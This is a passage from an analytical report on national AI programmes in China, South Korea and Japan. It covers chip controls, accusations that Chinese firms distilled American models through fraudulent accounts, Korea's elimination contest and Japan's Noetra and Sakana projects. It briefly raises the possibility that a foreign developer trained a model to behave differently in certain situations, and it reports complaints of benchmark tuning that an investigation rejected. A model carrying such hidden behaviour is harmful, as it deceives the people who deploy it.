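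The figure describes one site. China does slightly better in a national comparison, with about 10 percent of the world's AI chips located there. A single training run also doesn't need the world's largest data centre. V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶, so the difference in final training runs may be less than tenfold. The chip shortage hurts other work more. A laboratory with few chips can try fewer ideas, generate less practice material for reinforcement learning and serve fewer customers, which leaves it less money to buy more chips.

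Huawei's chips have so far been more useful for running models for users than for training them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, as officials wanted, but had gone back to Nvidia after repeated technical failures. Training requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, so one unreliable part can stop them all, whereas a failure while serving users interrupts only a few answers. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

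Whether the controls have worked depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Chinese models have stayed within a year of the frontier since mid-2024 despite the controls, but the controls may be why such well-engineered models are still months behind. The November 2026 tightening should provide better evidence. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

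### How much comes from distillation

American officials say distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger American models, also helps explain China's progress. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder.

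In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, which answers the charge that the method is improper but not the charge that companies broke the American developers' terms of use or hid their identities to get access.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports disagreement over the importance of distillation. An unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three had reasons to say what they did, since the official's view supports tighter controls and the other view protects the companies' reputation.

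The most specific public numbers come from Anthropic, which is also an interested party. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 5,000 tokens each, a generous estimate, that would be about 80 billion tokens, or a quarter of one percent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. These exchanges therefore cannot have replaced pretraining, but they could have helped a great deal in post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can change how a model reasons or uses tools. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, the company whose engineering is best documented.

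Some of the test results fit the American view. A model trained on another model's answers would do best on familiar kinds of questions and worse on private tests, as V4 Pro does. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. American companies block most requests for exploits, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few examples to learn from. Neither pattern proves distillation, because a developer would get much the same results if it had trained its model for the well-known benchmarks or had too few chips for long practical exercises.

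Distillation also cannot explain why Chinese models cost so little to train and run. Claude's answers do not show how to compress a model's memory or keep 2,048 chips busy when the links between them are slow. DeepSeek said in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that many web pages in its training data contained such outputs. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled", which seems about right for the leading Chinese models in general. Distillation probably explains some of their speed in post-training but little else.

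American laboratories are now trying to shut off this access. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes Washington and the laboratories as moving against smuggled chips, rented chips and copied outputs in the same month. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell which measure was responsible. Stopping only the copying would, in principle, test whether chips cause most of the lag, because if they do, the lag should not grow when the copying stops.

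### What the state pays for

None of the models described above came from a government laboratory. A hedge fund's profits funded DeepSeek, Alibaba is a shopping and cloud company, and venture investors and large internet companies back Moonshot. Z.ai has raised money from several city governments and from the stock market. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had risen to about $65 billion by July, though its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Gul contrasts America's three leading frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese firms, any of which may produce the next surprise.

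Chinese AI companies follow the frontier so closely largely for commercial reasons. A young company that cannot outspend OpenAI can attract customers and engineers by giving away the best open model, and each release forces its Chinese rivals to respond.

The state spends much more on chips than on models. The third round of its semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national fund for AI companies, started in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), which is less than Anthropic spent on computing in one recent quarter. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Cities also offer cheap electricity and vouchers for computing time.

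The state also makes developers' work harder in some ways. Companies must register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, and make sure the answers stay within political limits. Officials help Huawei by steering buyers away from Nvidia, but this makes training slower or less reliable for the laboratories. If the government's only aim were to have the best possible model next year, it would let the laboratories buy as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as they could get.

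### What Beijing wants from AI

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was preoccupied with superhuman AI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. Official documents since 2025 support their argument. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for development focused on applications and for self-reliance in chips and basic software.

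Four months later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which has since been the main guide for ministries and provinces. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in fields from manufacturing and farming to health care and public administration. It sets no date for matching or passing American models, whereas the 2017 plan referred to first-mover advantage and world leadership.

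China is putting its emphasis on manufacturing into practice. According to the International Federation of Robotics, it installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. Factories that already use robots are customers for AI developers and a source of data about physical work that American laboratories would find hard to collect.

There are two good reasons not to take the documents at face value. First, a government that wanted the most capable model first but lacked the chips might well talk about applications in the meantime, and its heavy spending on semiconductors would serve either goal. Second, the companies state more ambitious goals than the documents do. Liang has said that DeepSeek aims to build artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.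 The state can benefit from the companies' pursuit of these goals without including them in its plans.

How Beijing distributes its scarce chips is better evidence of its aims than what it publishes. Dozens of companies compete for the chips, and much of the supply goes to serving users. If Beijing wanted to reach the frontier first, it would make sense to pool them in one or two laboratories, as it has pooled resources for rockets and nuclear weapons. The current distribution suggests that it wants good AI in use everywhere and can accept being some months late. It could change course quickly, though, because the chips are already in China and many of the companies that own them would find it hard to refuse an order to share them.

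## South Korea: a contest to train models from scratch

South Korea's government takes a more direct part in building models than China's does. It gives teams of companies chips and data, tests their models and drops a team about every six months. In return, each team has to train its own model without using a foreign developer's weights. The science ministry launched this contest, the national AI foundation model project, in June 2025. It asked teams to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

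### Chips and data from the state

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by the internet company Naver, the research arm of the electronics group LG, the phone company SK Telecom, the startup Upstage and NC AI, an offshoot of a games company. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the contest and points out that Naver, LG and SK Telecom had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared. The ministry planned to cut one team per round until two remained at the end of 2026, and then to give those two teams more chips throughout 2027.

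For the first round, the government rented chips equivalent to about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on shared data for all the teams, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. Korean text is scarce. SK Telecom's own crawl of the Korean web came to 1.37 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, compared with 9.1 trillion in its English web collection. The government also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

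Kan and colleagues put the project's total budget at about $350 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every three days in the third quarter of 2026. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who presents the project in public, later said the government had known that elimination might stigmatize the losers. He said it still saw intense competition as the way to overcome its lack of resources. But a contest also splits those resources, because several teams each need enough chips to train a large model.

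### How much of a model must be home-made

The ministry removed two of the five teams after the first evaluation, in January 2026. The original plan was to remove only the team that came last, which was NC AI. The ministry also removed Naver because its model used vision and audio encoders from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, although Naver had trained its own language model. An encoder is a separate network, usually much smaller than the language model, that turns a picture or a sound into numbers the language model can process.

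Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could replace the Qwen ones at any time. It also had grounds to complain about the rules because, according to Kan and colleagues, the government had not made clear what the teams could take from open-source models. The government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that foreign designs were acceptable, but that teams had to train even auxiliary components from newly initialized weights.

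The best argument for the ministry's decision is that the contest was meant to teach Korean companies to build every part of a model. A team that borrows an encoder skips some of that work and avoids computation that its rivals have to do. If Naver could replace the encoders so easily, it could have done so before submitting. The security argument is weaker because Alibaba cannot recall weights that Naver has already downloaded, although outsiders cannot fully check how Alibaba trained them.

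Another team, Upstage, had also come under suspicion earlier that month. The head of Sionic AI, a Korean company, accused it of deriving its first model from one by the Chinese developer Z.ai, because some of the two models' weights were very similar. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologized. The similar weights came from normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. These layers' weights usually start at the same value and change little, so they look alike even in unrelated models.

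The rule applies only to weights, so teams can borrow almost everything else. Motif Technologies, which later replaced Naver, took about 70 percent of its pretraining data from collections that Nvidia offers for free, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Its model combines Motif's own attention design with DeepSeek's method of compressing memory, and the company used Nvidia's software for reinforcement learning.

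A team can also build a new model from its own earlier one. LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by making its previous model deeper and wider and then training it further, a technique called upcycling. Upstage reused a small part of its previous model. In a test on a slightly smaller version, this cut the number of tokens needed to reach a given training loss from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. Saving about 9 billion tokens is trivial in a run of 12 trillion, unless the advantage keeps growing. In practice, "from scratch" means that a company's line of models started from random weights and has never used anyone else's weights.

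### The four models

After removing Naver, the ministry held an extra selection to replace it and chose Motif, a startup that split off from the AI software company Moreh in February 2025. The four remaining teams released their second-round models in July 2026. The table shows their training compute, estimated with the usual rule of thumb, and their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, as reported by 서 (2026) in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*.

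| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG | 750 billion | 37 billion | – | – | 31 |

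The fewer active parameters a model had, the higher it scored. With only four models this could be a coincidence, but it shows that a bigger model was not enough to win. DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain V4 Pro, six to ten times as many as were used for each of the three Korean models with an estimate.

Motif's post-training may explain part of its lead, although DeepSeek and Upstage also trained specialist models and distilled them into one. Motif trained six of its seven specialists with reinforcement learning, in fields such as mathematics, office work and using a computer terminal. It trained the seventh, for software engineering, on examples of successful work. To discourage made-up answers, Motif gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a hard question, about 0.67 for a partial one, 0.33 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Leaving partial answers aside,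 guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

During pretraining, the component that routes tokens to experts occasionally stopped spreading the work among them in some early layers. Experts that receive few tokens learn little, so the router picks them even less often. Motif's engineers replaced each faulty router with a copy from a working neighbouring layer, and the problem did not come back. Experience with fixing such problems is hard to get from downloaded weights, and it is one of the main things South Korea can gain from training its own models.

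Upstage designed Solar Open 2 for long tasks. Three quarters of its layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of storing numbers for every token, so the model can handle a million tokens with about a quarter of the usual memory and computation. More than 80 percent of its training mixture is English, but its tokenizer favours Korean. It fits about 24 percent more text into each token than the best foreign tokenizer on a set of Korean office tasks, which makes the model cheaper to use in Korean.

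The gains from LG's larger model were uneven. K-EXAONE 2.0 has more than three times as many parameters as its predecessor, and its average over 24 benchmarks rose from 63.3 to 70.1, according to LG AI Research. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 68 percent, up from 49. But the table on the model's download page, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, shows almost no change on a test of broad knowledge and a slight decline on one of the mathematics competitions.

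In the same table, DeepSeek's V4 Pro beats K-EXAONE 2.0 on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, including every test in Korean. A national model is not necessarily better at the national language than a foreign one. By contrast, SK Telecom and Upstage both report that their models match or beat the open models they chose for comparison on Korean tests.

K-EXAONE 2.0 beat V4 Pro on one test of finding information in long documents and on both safety tests. On ROK-Fortress, which assesses safety in geopolitically sensitive situations, it scored 89.5 to V4 Pro's 47.6. LG ran the comparison itself, but a gap that large suggests a practical reason to have a Korean model even when a stronger Chinese one is free.

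### Why the best-scoring team lost

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. Lee (2026) gives the scoring in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

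The ministry kept the teams' total scores secret but said that a different team had come first in each part. All four had scored at least 31 on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif's score of 47 put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, which would put it ahead of American open models too.

Ryu said that Motif had outstanding technology but did somewhat worse than the others on usability and practical application. The scoring made such a result possible. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a state agency's tests for the other 15. If the ministry converted the index scores proportionally, Motif's lead of 16 index points over LG was worth only 4 points out of 100, less than a team could lose in the user evaluation alone.

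The ministry praised the surviving teams partly for things other than their models' abilities, such as SK Telecom's large commercial deployments and Upstage's work with the web portal Daum, which it had connected to its model, and with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. It also rated LG highly for reliability and risk management. These criteria are sensible for a programme meant to get Korean companies and public offices to use Korean AI, but they favour companies that already have customers and do little to identify the team most likely to reach the frontier.

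The benchmark results were also disputed, with complaints that developers had tuned models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting, so the ministry did not count the complaints against anyone, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Several of Motif's specialists closely match tests in the index, which covers office work, terminal use, scientific programming, long documents and the avoidance of false answers. But customers also want those abilities, so the overlap is weak evidence that Motif gamed the tests.

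The human part of the evaluation is harder to check because the ministry would not publish the individual scores from the experts and professional users. The ministry also drew 200 members of the public at random from about 1,400 applicants, and 185 of them tested the models. Their votes counted for 10 points but, according to the ministry, did not affect who advanced.

서 (2026) collected proposals for the third round in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed capping the weight of foreign indexes at 20 to 30 percent, arguing that otherwise the national budget would go towards climbing a foreign leaderboard. The August round was already within that limit. He also wanted the ministry to measure usability with reproducible figures, such as response time and the cost of running the model. Such figures would have made Motif's elimination much easier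 to defend. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University asked for the criteria in advance, so that the losing team could accept the result.

### What the money bought, and how far it reached

Training a respectable model was cheap. The ministry values its chip support for the third round at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months. If each team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, that comes to almost $7 per chip per hour. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 on 512 of these chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours, which would cost just under $6 million at that price. Experiments, data and salaries would add to that.

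About 17 months after becoming a separate company, Motif released a model that ranked tenth in the world. Its staff had already trained smaller models, and much of their speed came from using work others had published, including Nvidia's data and DeepSeek's designs.

Judged by the Artificial Analysis index, the three surviving models fell well short of the 95 percent target. Motif 3 ranked tenth with a score of 47, so the best model in the world scored at least that, and the survivors reached at most 79, 74 and 66 percent of the best score. Motif 3 itself could have reached 95 percent only if no model had scored 50 or more. Percentages of an index score are a crude measure, but the survivors missed the target by too wide a margin for that imprecision to change the conclusion.

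The time lag is easiest to see for LG, whose K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 82 percent on the PhD-level science test GPQA Diamond and 68 percent on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had reported 83 and 69 percent for its o3 model in April 2025, so LG was about 15 months behind on these two tests. LG had the lowest index score of the four teams, so Motif must be closer to the frontier. However, both tests are well known, which tends to make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is.

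Ryu said in August that the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first round, and that this strengthened South Korea's position as one of the three leading AI powers. A country can rank third and still be far behind the top two. Within weeks the government was reconsidering the project, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

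### The frontier programme

In early October the ministry confirmed that it would add a second, much larger programme. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data. Participating companies must match the public money with private funds. The government would receive shares in return, possibly in a new company set up for the purpose, so that the public would share in any profits.

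Ryu traced the change to Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had moved the global competition into a different phase in April. The government had to choose between giving several companies a few more chips each and putting everything it had into one effort. It asked the companies in the contest, and they said that competing at the frontier would require a single, concentrated effort.

Security was another reason. In July, after the American restrictions on Mythos 5, Bae announced that South Korea would train its existing national models on security data to produce a cyberdefence model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*).

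The new chips would let South Korea do a final training run as large as the best-documented Chinese ones. At the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K2, 10,000 B200s would carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 70 days, three times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro, and Vera Rubin chips are faster than B200s. The price comes to about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably includes servers, networks and other costs. South Korea would still have far less money for the work around that run, since the public contribution is about what Anthropic spends on computing in a month.

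The stated aim is to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, so even the "frontier" programme is a plan to follow closely behind the most advanced developers.

Critics ask why the country needs both programmes. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee (2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public institutions to prefer a frontier model once one exists, and sees little reason to continue with the weaker national models after that just for the sake of the policy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against paying twice for the same datasets and recommended that the government consider improving the existing models. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, wrote that South Korea had lacked a strategy. He did not accept that the world had changed since 2025, because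 American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government designed the contest.

Bae answers that many industries do not need a massive model and would do better with one adapted to their field, at a reasonable cost and speed. LG's experience supports him. The interior ministry has chosen EXAONE 4.5, a separate LG model that works with images as well as text, to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and the food and drug ministry uses it to help review new medicines. Such work does not require the best model in the world. But a company can also adapt a model it did not train from scratch, so Bae's argument is a better case for spending on applications than for a second set of base models.

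The government has tried to connect the two programmes. It expects to choose the contest's two finalists in February 2027, and the frontier programme should begin in March. Each finalist can join the frontier programme or develop its own model further for particular industries. If both join, the critics will largely have been right about duplication, but the contest will have served as a selection round for the larger project. Motif's elimination would then look like a greater loss, because the frontier programme needs the kind of technical strength that counted for little in the August scoring. Motif could still apply, since the ministry plans an open call.

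Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It gives the science ministry 29.7 trillion won, of which 9.4 trillion ($7 billion) is for AI, including models, computing power and industrial use, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. The planned frontier programme would cost half that amount. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University argues that the record budget will help industry only if the government also becomes the first customer of Korean AI companies, instead of building its own chatbots.

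Choi also objected that the target keeps moving, a problem that money alone cannot solve. He said the first project had set out to build a frontier model too, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The aim of matching the leading Chinese open models has the same problem.

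## Japan: from adapting foreign models to training its own

Japan's disclosed public spending on AI is among the highest of any country, but none of its models is near the frontier. In 2024 and 2025 the government divided its support among many small teams, some of which adapted foreign models because that was quicker and cheaper than training their own from scratch. In 2026 it chose a single company, Noetra, to receive up to 1 trillion yen to develop a large Japanese model for robots.

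### Computing time for many teams

The industry ministry, METI, and its research-funding agency, NEDO, started a programme called GENIAC in February 2024. Developers apply with a project, and those selected get help paying for cloud computing, typically for about six months. In June 2026 the programme took on 16 new projects, according to ZDNet Korea.

GENIAC awards computing power in rounds, as South Korea's contest does, but it doesn't eliminate teams to arrive at a single winner or require them to train models from scratch. In the first round, the Tokyo company ABEJA continued training a model from the French company Mistral, while Preferred Networks, also from Tokyo, trained PLaMo-100B from scratch. The National Institute of Informatics began training LLM-jp-3 172B with GENIAC's support and finished with money from the education ministry.

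The table compares these two models with Fugaku-LLM, which a group of universities and companies trained on a public supercomputer. Training compute is estimated using the usual rule of thumb, and the developers reported their own results.

| Model (2024) | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | 13 billion | 0.38 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 5.5 out of 10 on a Japanese conversation test |
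| PLaMo-100B | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Better than GPT-3.5 on a set of Japanese tests |

PLaMo-100B came out about a year and a half after GPT-4, and LLM-jp-3 172B about two years after the first ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Both comparisons used tests in Japanese, where a Japanese developer should do best, so the lag in general ability was probably longer. The results are two years old, so they don't show how far behind Japanese developers are today.

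LLM-jp-3 172B took more computation to train than SK Telecom's A.X K2, which came out in July 2026 and is far more capable. Japan could therefore already do training runs on the Korean scale in 2024. The Korean teams had more recent published methods to work from and put much more effort into data and reinforcement learning. Their government also kept paying the surviving teams for one model after another. When a GENIAC team's six months run out, it has to apply again or find its own money for the next model, which makes it harder to build on what it has just learned.

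### The public machines

Japan has long built supercomputers for science. One of them, Fugaku in Kobe, runs on general-purpose processors designed by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Chavez notes that the project's documents gave independence from foreign technology as a reason for training Fugaku-LLM there. The model may be the most thoroughly Japanese language model yet, though TSMC made the processors in Taiwan. General-purpose processors are poorly suited to training large models, and Fugaku-LLM was trained with only about a tenth of the computation used for GPT-3 four years earlier.

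ABCI 3.0, near Tokyo, uses Nvidia chips instead. It belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Chavez put its cost at about $226 million and estimated in 2024 that it would have about 3,000 H200 chips, but AIST later reported 6,128. If all of them ran at the speed per chip that SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, which it trained on the same type of chip, ABCI 3.0 would do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 75 days, more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro.

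Japan has enough public computing power for one training run on the scale of a leading Chinese model. But ABCI serves many researchers and companies at once, and AIST would have to turn most of them away for about two months to do the run. The run would also require a team that knew how to carry it out, and chips for the experiments beforehand.

### One trillion yen for Noetra

On 30 June 2026 METI chose Noetra, a new company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to develop a large Japanese model. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that the ministry promised 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for the first year and up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years. According to 李, in *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来*, the government will check each year whether Noetra has met its targets before it pays more.

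Noetra has 44 investors, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). They include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the three largest banks, and several companies with their own AI models, such as Fujitsu, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. The announcement's list of major participants does not include Toyota or the phone company NTT, which also has its own language model. Noetra gets experienced researchers quickly by borrowing most of them from the member companies, AIST and Preferred Networks, but they may return to employers that compete with one another.

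The announcement gives no number of parameters. Japanese press reports in December 2025 had described a target of about 1 trillion, which would make the model somewhat smaller than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The company does give dates:

| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2027 | First models for reasoning and Japanese text |
| April 2027 | Construction of Noetra's own computing centre begins |
| June 2028 | The centre opens, with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips |
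| Year to March 2029 | A model that handles text, images, video and sound together |
| Year to March 2031 | A model that understands physical space, for use in robots |

Noetra began full-scale research in July 2026 on computers rented from providers in Japan. It had no model to test at that point, so there were no benchmark results.

The planned centre, in Sakai near Osaka, is large. At the speed SK Telecom planned for its B200 chips, 27,500 chips would carry out 8 or 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 70 days, close to the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and Rubin chips are faster. But Noetra will not have the centre until mid-2028. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will by then be about four times its late-2026 level.

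The chips may also cost more than the government is offering. South Korea has budgeted $290,000 per chip for its Rubin systems, and at that price 27,500 chips would cost about $8 billion. The two governments may be counting different units, since Nvidia also sells Rubin chips in pairs, but the member companies will probably have to pay much of the cost.

Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, calls the company a last chance for Japan to matter in the coming wave of AI (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). At the launch he described it as a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI (蕃新聞, 2026, *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！*). Noetra is concentrating on physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment, rather than trying to beat OpenAI at chatbots.

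This narrower first-mover aim can make sense for a country well behind the frontier. Text for training a chatbot is on the public web, but records of how a skilled worker machines a part or how a robot arm fails are inside companies, many of which are Noetra's shareholders. Japan also has a strong reason to want the product, because its working-age population has been shrinking since 1995. About half of the world's industrial robots come from Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics, as cited by 李.

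China has much the same advantage on a larger scale because it has many more robots. The Japanese government has set a very ambitious goal of having 10 million AI robots at work in 18 sectors by 2040, which would require about 700,000 a year from now on. That is more than twice the number of industrial robots China installed in 2024, although the Japanese target also covers robots for restaurants and hospitals.

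張 (2026), in *繞著地球看AI-從AI消費國到AI生產國*, objects that a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI relies entirely on Nvidia for its computing power, and notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke first at its launch. As with other national models that rely on imported chips, this dependence would limit Noetra's future training more than the models it has already trained.

### How Japanese is a Japanese model?

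Much of what Japanese companies sell as Japanese AI is adapted from foreign models. In June 2024 the Tokyo company ELYZA released a Japanese version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, about two months after Meta published the original. ELYZA reported that the model beat GPT-4 on two sets of Japanese tasks. PLaMo-100B, which Preferred Networks trained from scratch, reached a similar result later and at far greater cost, so adapting a foreign model made more sense for a company that only wanted good answers in Japanese.

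The online retailer Rakuten openly used this method for its first language model, a further-trained version of a small Mistral model, in March 2024. Its much larger Rakuten AI 3.0 is more contentious. Rakuten presented it in December 2025 as a GENIAC project with about 700 billion parameters, but reports have since linked it to DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion.

A similar size and design would show only that Rakuten had followed DeepSeek's published architecture, which even South Korea's strict rules allow. Anyone can check whether Rakuten also started from DeepSeek's weights by comparing the two models' weights, if they avoid the mistake that Upstage's accuser made. If most of the other weights are close to DeepSeek's, then DeepSeek did most of the training and Rakuten adjusted the result. DeepSeek's licence permits that, but the public would have helped to pay for an adaptation of a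 Chinese model that passed as Japan's largest.

Whether it matters that a Japanese model was adapted from a foreign one depends on why the government wanted a Japanese model. A hospital that needs to keep its data on site can use adapted Chinese weights just as well. A defence ministry has more to worry about, because it can't rule out that the original developer trained the model to behave differently in certain situations. If the government wants Japanese engineers to learn pretraining, adapting finished weights does little to help. GENIAC supports both adaptation and pretraining, so the number of models it has funded doesn't show how many teams can train one themselves.

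### Sakana AI starts pretraining

Sakana AI, which offered its Fugu system as a substitute during the June 2026 shutdown, long deliberately avoided training large models. It first studied ways to get more out of existing ones. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues combined the weights of a Japanese model and two English-language mathematics models, all descended from the same Mistral model. A program tested many mixtures and used the best as the starting point for new ones, in imitation of natural selection. On mathematics problems written in Japanese, the three original models got 10, 18 and 30 percent right, and the best mixture got 52 percent. Merging needed far less computation than training, but it relied on models that others had already trained.

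Sakana's commercial products also depend on foreign models. Besides Fugu, it offers Namazu, which adapts open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese language, culture and business, according to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026).

On 26 October 2026 Sakana AI announced that it would pretrain its own series of language models, provisionally called Sawara. It expects to release a small version in spring 2027 if all goes well, and a larger one is due later that year (Sakana AI, 2026). There are no benchmark results yet because neither model exists.

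David Ha, the chief executive, gives an economic reason for having waited. He calls foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history, and told CNBC that training one from scratch is now feasible for a company like his (杨 (2026), in *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产*). The Korean contest supports his point about cost, since A.X K2's final training run would come to about $6 million. But if models lose value that fast, the small version of Sawara will be worth much less a year after its release, and Sakana will have to keep paying for new models.

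Ha's other reasons are about control. He says Japan's AI sovereignty depends on being able to pretrain models, adjust them to Japanese values afterwards, and combine them with the best foreign ones. Sakana sold the last two but couldn't pretrain models. It wants to install Sawara on customers' own computers so manufacturers don't have to send their data elsewhere.

The armed forces and intelligence services have an even stronger interest in this. 김 reports that Sakana announced a subsidiary on 30 November, Sakana Defense, to supply them with AI that Japan can develop and operate itself. Fugu would be a poor fit for secret work whenever it sends requests to foreign companies' servers, and Namazu's DeepSeek weights would be awkward in a system meant to guard against China. Sawara could solve both problems if it is good enough to use, but the subsidiary will be operating before the first version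 is ready.

Sakana is also an investor in Noetra, so it will support one national model while training another. The two projects overlap less than South Korea's two programmes, because Sakana is paying for a smaller model and Noetra's main goal is robotics. But both are starting with Japanese language models and want manufacturers as customers.

### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

The largest Japanese investment in frontier AI is SoftBank Group's stake in OpenAI, an American company. SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion. It expected this to raise its share to about 13 percent and its total investment to $64.6 billion, which is ten times the most that the Japanese government has offered Noetra.

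SoftBank's phone company, SoftBank Corp., is a core member of Noetra, while the wider group has a stake in OpenAI. Japan Herald's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* describes that stake as part of a group strategy that also includes data centres, chip design and robotics. SoftBank and OpenAI also have a joint company that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses.

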